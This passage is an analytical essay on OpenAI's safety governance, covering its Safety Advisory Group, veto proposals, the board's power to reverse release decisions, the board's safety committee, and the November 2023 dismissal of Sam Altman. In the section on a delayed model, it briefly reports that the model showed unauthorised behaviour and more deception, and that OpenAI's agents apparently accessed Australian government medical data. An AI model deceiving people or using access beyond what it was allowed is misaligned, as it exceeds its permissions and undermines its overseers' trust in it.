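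Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four parties has a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger. If one of them decides alone, the danger gets through 30 percent of the time. If all four must approve and their mistakes are independent, it gets through less than 1 percent of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). But requiring all four to approve also blocks more safe releases. If each party has a 10 percent chance of objecting to a safe release, at least one of them will block it about 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). That would be intolerable for an ordinary product, but it is easier to accept when a missed danger could kill many people and a mistaken veto would delay a launch.

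The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the four parties are independent. All four would rely on the same tests by the same small team, and the leadership chooses SAG's members. If the Preparedness team missed an ability, the other three would probably miss it too, and their vetoes would add little protection. The vetoes would add much more if everyone had seen the evidence and the chief executive wanted to go ahead regardless.

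Akash, citing thezvi, made the narrower recommendation that OpenAI give a veto to SAG's Chair and to the head of the Preparedness team. Akash wrote that if either of them thought a model was unacceptably likely to cause a catastrophe, that was a good reason not to develop or release it, whatever the chief executive believed.

A commenter on Akash's post thought this was less obvious than it seemed, because a veto affects who gets the job. A company may appoint someone cautious and independent to an advisory post, but choose someone more agreeable if the post carries a veto. The commenter would rather have an adviser who notices problems and has to persuade people than one who can block a release but never sees a reason to.

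The commenter's objection is strong in OpenAI's case because the leadership made the appointments. It supports changing who appoints SAG's Chair as much as it supports removing the veto. Neither thezvi nor Akash proposed having the board choose the Chair, but that would prevent the chief executive from giving the post to a dependable ally.

OpenAI listed "a final decision-maker" as one of the aims of the structure, along with a dedicated team and an advisory group with varied perspectives, but gave almost no reason for having a single decision-maker. The filibuster clause suggests that the company was worried about deadlock. Other reasonable arguments for the arrangement include making one person answerable for the result and letting the company respond quickly in an emergency. The need for speed is a reason to let someone stop a dangerous model at once, but it doesn't explain why one person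 should be able to proceed when the company's own safety advisers object.

### Outside members and Madry's reply

thezvi also thought SAG should have some members from outside OpenAI. An audience member had put the same point to Madry on 9 December, nine days before the company published the framework. The questioner argued that a group made up only of employees has a clear selection bias, since it contains only people who chose to work at OpenAI, and asked about bringing in academics or independent safety researchers as auditors.

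Madry called it a good point. He replied that SAG's role was to guide the company's internal governance, and that its members could still consider outside evidence. He said OpenAI was working to build up a community of red teamers and third-party auditors. "I really don't like groupthink," he told the audience, adding that a limited number of people with similar experiences would fall into it however brilliant they were.

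The published framework provided for auditors but reserved no seats for outsiders. Auditors only partly address the objection, because they can tell OpenAI whether a test was sound and a rating accurate, but SAG also has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a pause, and groupthink is a greater danger in that judgement. The independent directors were the only people in the process from outside the company's staff.

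Madry also told the audience that OpenAI planned to publish at least some versions of the monthly reports, without sensitive material about capabilities. The framework did not include this plan.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led it. Altman therefore helped oversee decisions that the beta framework assigned to him as chief executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

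Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee that September and that its powers grew from making recommendations to delaying launches. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. According to OpenAI, its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

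On paper the board already had the broader power to reverse any decision under the framework, but a right to delay is easier to use. Four directors who follow the subject closely can ask for more time without concluding that the chief executive was wrong, and regular briefings make them more likely to hear about a launch before it happens. But the briefings come from the leadership, whose decision the committee is supposed to check, whereas the beta framework's monthly report came from the people doing the tests.

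Kolter described the power more modestly in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), saying the committee could "request delays" to a release until the company had put particular protections in place. A request that the company may refuse is much weaker than an order. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB wrote that the committee could delay or block releases. OpenAI's announcement called it an authority to delay, so Kolter may have been speaking loosely.

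When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, Kolter stayed on the nonprofit's board but did not join the for-profit company's board. UNB reports that he can attend the for-profit board's meetings and see all its safety information under a memorandum of understanding with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Kolter and Bonta are the only people named in the memorandum. The agreement gives an outside authority some interest in whether the committee does its job, which the 2023 arrangement did not.

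### SAG in the 2025 version

In the 2025 version, OpenAI made SAG's duties more specific. SAG decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, approves the company's explanations of how each severe harm could occur, and determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which largely clears up the confusion over who decides a model's rating. SAG then judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections.

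Leadership still makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The clause about filibustering remains almost word for word. Changes to other provisions reduced the board's role.

| | Beta framework, 2023 | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing SAG | The leadership, after consulting the board | The leadership |
| Regular reporting | Monthly, to SAG, the leadership and the board | Reports on each covered model, to SAG |
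| Information for directors | Documents sent without their having to ask | The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" |
| Reversing a decision | The board | The board |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |

The loss of the monthly report matters most because, although the committee can still demand information, directors have to know something is wrong before they can ask about it. OpenAI may well send them regular reports under other arrangements, but it no longer promises to do so in this document.

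OpenAI said it was replacing drills with continuous red teaming and assessment of its safeguards, which it considered more durable. Red teaming shows whether a safeguard works, but it is a poor substitute for a drill, which shows whether people know whom to call and whether a manager will stop a profitable project at short notice. There appears to be no public account of any drill that OpenAI held under the beta framework.

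Employees can now ask for a summary of a model's test results and of SAG's recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. A chief executive who overrode SAG would therefore have to expect colleagues to find out. SAG can also seek opinions from independent experts, which partly meets what thezvi and the person who questioned Madry wanted, but SAG decides whether to ask for them.

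### Has anyone used these powers?

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of SAG or the board delaying, blocking or reversing a release. In a 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, Fortune reported.

The closest public example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the company announced that it was holding the model back because its researchers had raised concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson's *Scrapping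 Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) added that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

This is good evidence that safety staff could influence a release at OpenAI, even just before its annual developer conference. But neither account mentions SAG or the board, so it does not show that the formal process worked. OpenAI may have made the decision outside that process, because the reported problems concerned the model's behavior, while the framework's ratings measure capabilities.

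The board's power to reverse decisions can have an effect even if the board never uses it. A chief executive who expects the board to object may drop a plan before it gets that far. Outsiders could not tell this apart from a board that had approved everything put in front of it. OpenAI could settle the matter without revealing secrets by publishing how often SAG had advised against a release and how often the leadership had followed the advice.

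Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He noted that the company had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had apparently waited several weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether companies may release them. His argument also applies to thezvi's four vetoes, since people inside OpenAI or on its board would hold all of them. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and no veto at OpenAI could stop a less careful rival from releasing something equally dangerous.

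## The November 2023 board crisis and its influence on the decision rules

When OpenAI published the beta framework, two of the three directors who could reverse the chief executive's decisions had been on the board for less than a month. The previous board had dismissed Altman on 17 November, and three of the four directors who voted to remove him stepped down as part of his return. The evidence that the crisis led to the board's new powers is weaker than much of the press coverage implied, although the timing suggests that it did.

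### From Altman's dismissal to his return

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced, as Fortune reported, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, "hindering" the board's ability to do its job, but they gave no examples.

Brockman resigned as president. Madry, the main author of the coming framework, was one of a small group of leaders who also quit in protest, and he was outside the company for five days. Murati became interim chief executive and moved to rehire Altman. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and on Monday 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2023).

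On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire both men. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Microsoft was to have a non-voting observer.

Altman and Taylor told staff their plans on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Altman thanked "Aleksander" and two other researchers for rejoining, and named research and safety work as the first of three priorities. Taylor promised a larger board, a better governance structure and an independent review of what had happened. On 8 December he added that the board would keep strengthening corporate governance during the review. Neither man mentioned the Preparedness Framework.

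### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner gave her fullest public account six months later, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied. For example, she said that the directors learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

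In the example most relevant to the framework, Toner said Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's "small number of formal safety processes", so they could not tell how well the processes were working or what needed to change. She did not say which processes she meant.

According to Toner, the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes for the board before autumn 2023. Then, mostly in October, two executives told the directors that they, too, could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots. The directors discussed this for several weeks. They told almost nobody except their lawyers before removing Altman, because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them.

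McCauley gave a similar account in a deposition that the jury in Musk v. Altman saw in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, but that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed. She listed resistance to oversight among her concerns about Altman and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

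Toner also testified by deposition. She said that directors were routinely left uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Lopatto's live coverage of the trial (2026) quoted her as saying that the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Altman's answers and the law firm's review

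Altman responded to the complaint about ChatGPT by saying that OpenAI had regarded the launch as a minor research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim review that quotes this response, accepts that the directors were not told in advance. It finds no clear misconduct, because nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule about what he had to report.

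Altman's replies to the other complaints were more general. At a United Nations conference two days after Toner's interview appeared, he said, "I disagree with her recollection of events," but declined to respond point by point, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*. In court in 2026, Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

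*An evaluation* noted in 2024 that Toner had given no details of her complaint about the safety processes and that no documents supported it. Hagey's reporting on the Deployment Safety Board and Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo have since supplied some of those details, so the complaint is now better supported.

The new board's reply was the independent review. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings:

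- The dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. It did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.
- The directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and their reasons for it.
- They had believed that dismissing Altman would reduce management problems, and had not expected it to destabilise the company.
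- They had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had been within their rights to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). When Toner gave her interview two months later, Taylor said he was disappointed that she was returning to the subject, and he cited the finding on product safety.

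That finding does not contradict Toner. A director can have no objection to any product and still be unable to rely on the chief executive's reports about safety reviews. The phrase "did not mandate removal" also leaves open whether the directors had good reason to remove Altman. OpenAI published only its own summary, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers concluded about his candour. *An evaluation* describes this as normal for an internal investigation, which is a fair defence of the company's conduct but does not make the summary stronger evidence.

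The trial also ended without a finding on the former directors' complaints, which remain sworn testimony. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that this ended the case before the jurors could consider its merits. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

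### The framework in four texts from October to December

If the crisis created the board's powers under the framework, descriptions from before 17 November should not mention those powers, and later ones might show them being added. Four dated texts allow a rough comparison.

| Text | Internal review and decisions | Board of directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summit report, 26 October | A "governance structure for accountability and oversight" | Not mentioned |
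| Madry's Senate statement, 6 December | An internal advisory body to "inform safety decisions" | Not mentioned |
| Madry's talk, 9 December | A Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations; monthly reports to it and to the leadership | Not mentioned |
| Beta framework, 18 December | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides | Gets monthly reports and other documents, and can reverse decisions |

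OpenAI appears to have added the board's powers in the last nine days. But the Senate statement and the talk are weak evidence for this, because Madry had good reason to leave the powers out of both even if they were already in the draft.

In his Senate statement, Mądry had two pages to cover all of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk, and he described the framework in five short points. He omitted the fast track for urgent risks, the safety drills and the outside audits, and did not say who would make the final decision. He mentioned the fast track, drills and audits in his talk three days later, and OpenAI is unlikely to have devised all three in that time.

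The published framework's introduction lists five key elements that closely follow the five points in the Senate statement. This list also omits the power to reverse decisions, although that power appears later in the same document. OpenAI could therefore leave the power out of a short summary even when it existed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a summary of this length would omit the power 80 percent of the time if the draft included it, and always if the draft did not. The omission would then raise the odds that the draft lacked the power by a factor of only 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). Someone who began with even odds would then see a 56 percent chance that the draft did not yet include it.

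The talk is slightly stronger evidence, because Madry named the recipients of the monthly reports and did not include the board. But he was answering off the cuff and had misunderstood the question, which was about how outsiders could report concerns to OpenAI. He also seems to have simplified the reporting line when he described it after the framework was finished. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* reported him as saying that his team would send its monthly report to the advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board. Under the framework published that day, the monthly report also went directly to the board.

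One change of wording between 6 and 18 December is more suggestive. The Senate statement said the advisory body would bring together expertise "to inform safety decisions", while the corresponding sentence of the framework said it would help the "leadership and Board of Directors" prepare for "the safety decisions they need to make". The added mention of the board could reflect a new role for the directors, or OpenAI may just have been more precise in the full document than in a statement for senators.

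A more basic weakness of the comparison is that both of Madry's descriptions date from after the crisis, so they cannot show what the draft contained before it. OpenAI could have added the powers in late November because of the crisis, before he wrote to the Senate, or on 15 December because of a lawyer's routine comment. Only the October report predates the dismissal, and in it OpenAI promised a governance structure without describing one. Either a board override or a committee of managers would fit that promise.

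### Three explanations for the board's powers

OpenAI may have planned the powers from the start. Madry told Bloomberg that the guidelines formalised many processes the company had already followed, and that he and his team had worked out the details over the past couple of months with feedback from colleagues. Two months before 18 December is mid-October, so that work began about a month before the dismissal. In his talk he said that the whole company had helped shape the governance part and that OpenAI was putting "finishing touches" to the document. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have completely redesigned the framework after the crisis.

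His remark to Bloomberg explains the tests better than the board's role. He was describing how OpenAI had evaluated models it had already released, and the GPT-4 reviews support him. There is no sign that OpenAI had routinely sent safety reports to the directors before, and by Toner's account they had been struggling to get accurate information. The couple of months also included the four weeks after Altman's return, plenty of time to add a few sentences about the board.

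The crisis may instead have led OpenAI to add the explicit powers. The best evidence is how closely those powers match the directors' complaints. Toner and McCauley said they could not rely on the chief executive for information, and the Preparedness Framework promised that directors would receive documents "without needing to proactively ask" so that they were "fully informed". Taylor had promised better governance less than three weeks earlier. Axios reported on the day of publication that OpenAI was trying to improve its governance after firing and rehiring Altman.

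But Axios described this as something OpenAI was doing "in addition to" assessing risk better, and did not attribute any particular clause to the crisis. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have made that connection publicly either. When the company listed its governance improvements in March 2024, it named new corporate guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees, but not the framework. (This is another short list, so the omission deserves as little weight as those in December.)

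The board's powers are also modest for a reaction to such a severe breakdown in trust. The chief executive still made every decision by default and chose the members of the advisory group. A board determined to prevent a repeat could have required its approval for any risky release. But the new directors had joined as part of Altman's return and may not have wanted to restrain him that tightly.

The match with the complaints has another possible explanation. If Toner is right that the directors were seeking better processes before the autumn, staff may have started writing the board into the framework for that reason. The dismissal and the board's new powers would then have had a common cause, and the provisions could have appeared even without the dismissal. This remains a guess, because Toner did not say that the old board had worked on the framework.

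The remaining possibility, which has the firmest support, is that the crisis changed how OpenAI presented the powers and how the public received them. OpenAI left the board's right to reverse decisions out of the framework's introduction but included it in the much shorter announcement, which thezvi quoted. After a month of questions about who controlled the company, OpenAI had an obvious reason to mention it there.

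News organisations then led with the board's right to overrule the chief executive. Bloomberg and Reuters put it in their headlines, and Bloomberg called it "another sign" that OpenAI was "empowering its directors". KION's headline was *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. SiliconANGLE reported that the plan "will give" the board a veto, which suggests a new power, although the board already controlled the company. The newsletter article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* opened by describing OpenAI as "retrenching after its November leadership shakeup". None of these passages cites a draft or an insider to show that the crisis had changed the rules.

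Some coverage had a different emphasis. Axios began with the attempt to make risk assessment more scientific, and IBJ with the dangers OpenAI was preparing for. But if OpenAI had published the same document on 16 November, few editors would have considered the board's authority over the chief executive news.

The crisis therefore clearly affected how people received the framework and very probably how OpenAI presented it. It may also have produced the clauses on reversal and reporting, and the evidence for this goes beyond timing because the clauses closely match the directors' complaints. The public texts cannot establish this. A draft from early November would, but OpenAI does not appear to have released one.

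### What the power to reverse decisions added

The power added little legally, because the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws already let a majority of directors order OpenAI to stop a release. In practice, the directors could use that authority only if they knew about the release and were willing to face the consequences of intervening.

The promise to send documents without being asked addressed the first of these conditions. Toner said that a board's main source of information about the company is the chief executive, and the monthly reports would give the directors another source. Such reports might have helped in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, but less with Microsoft's release in India.

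The power to reverse a decision also gave the directors a step short of dismissing the chief executive, an option thezvi had welcomed. Using it would have avoided several of the faults WilmerHale found in the events of November 2023, because before the board intervened, the advisory group would normally have put its reasons in writing and the chief executive would have had a chance to answer them.

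The power to reverse individual decisions probably would not have prevented the crisis. The four directors were not trying to stop a particular release. Toner said they had lost trust in Altman after years of incidents, each of which he could explain in an innocent-sounding way. A board can correct a bad decision by reversing it, but that does little to help if the board no longer believes its chief executive.

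The directors would still have faced pressure from staff and investors. The old board's right to dismiss Altman was never in doubt, yet he was back within five days. Taylor later said that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation. Toner gave several reasons: some staff were about to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, some feared the company would collapse, and others were afraid of retaliation if they opposed Altman. The directors would probably meet less resistance to delaying one model, since that would threaten far fewer people's jobs and savings than dismissing the chief executive, but they would remember what had happened to the old board.

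The effect of the decision rules also depended on who the directors were. Campbell, the former OpenAI employee who testified at the trial, worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Madry told IBJ that he believed the board took the risks of AI seriously. In December 2023 the board had only three voting members, so if the 2016 voting rules still applied, two of them could have reversed a decision.

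In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new outside directors. The framework did not bar him from voting on whether to reverse his own decisions.
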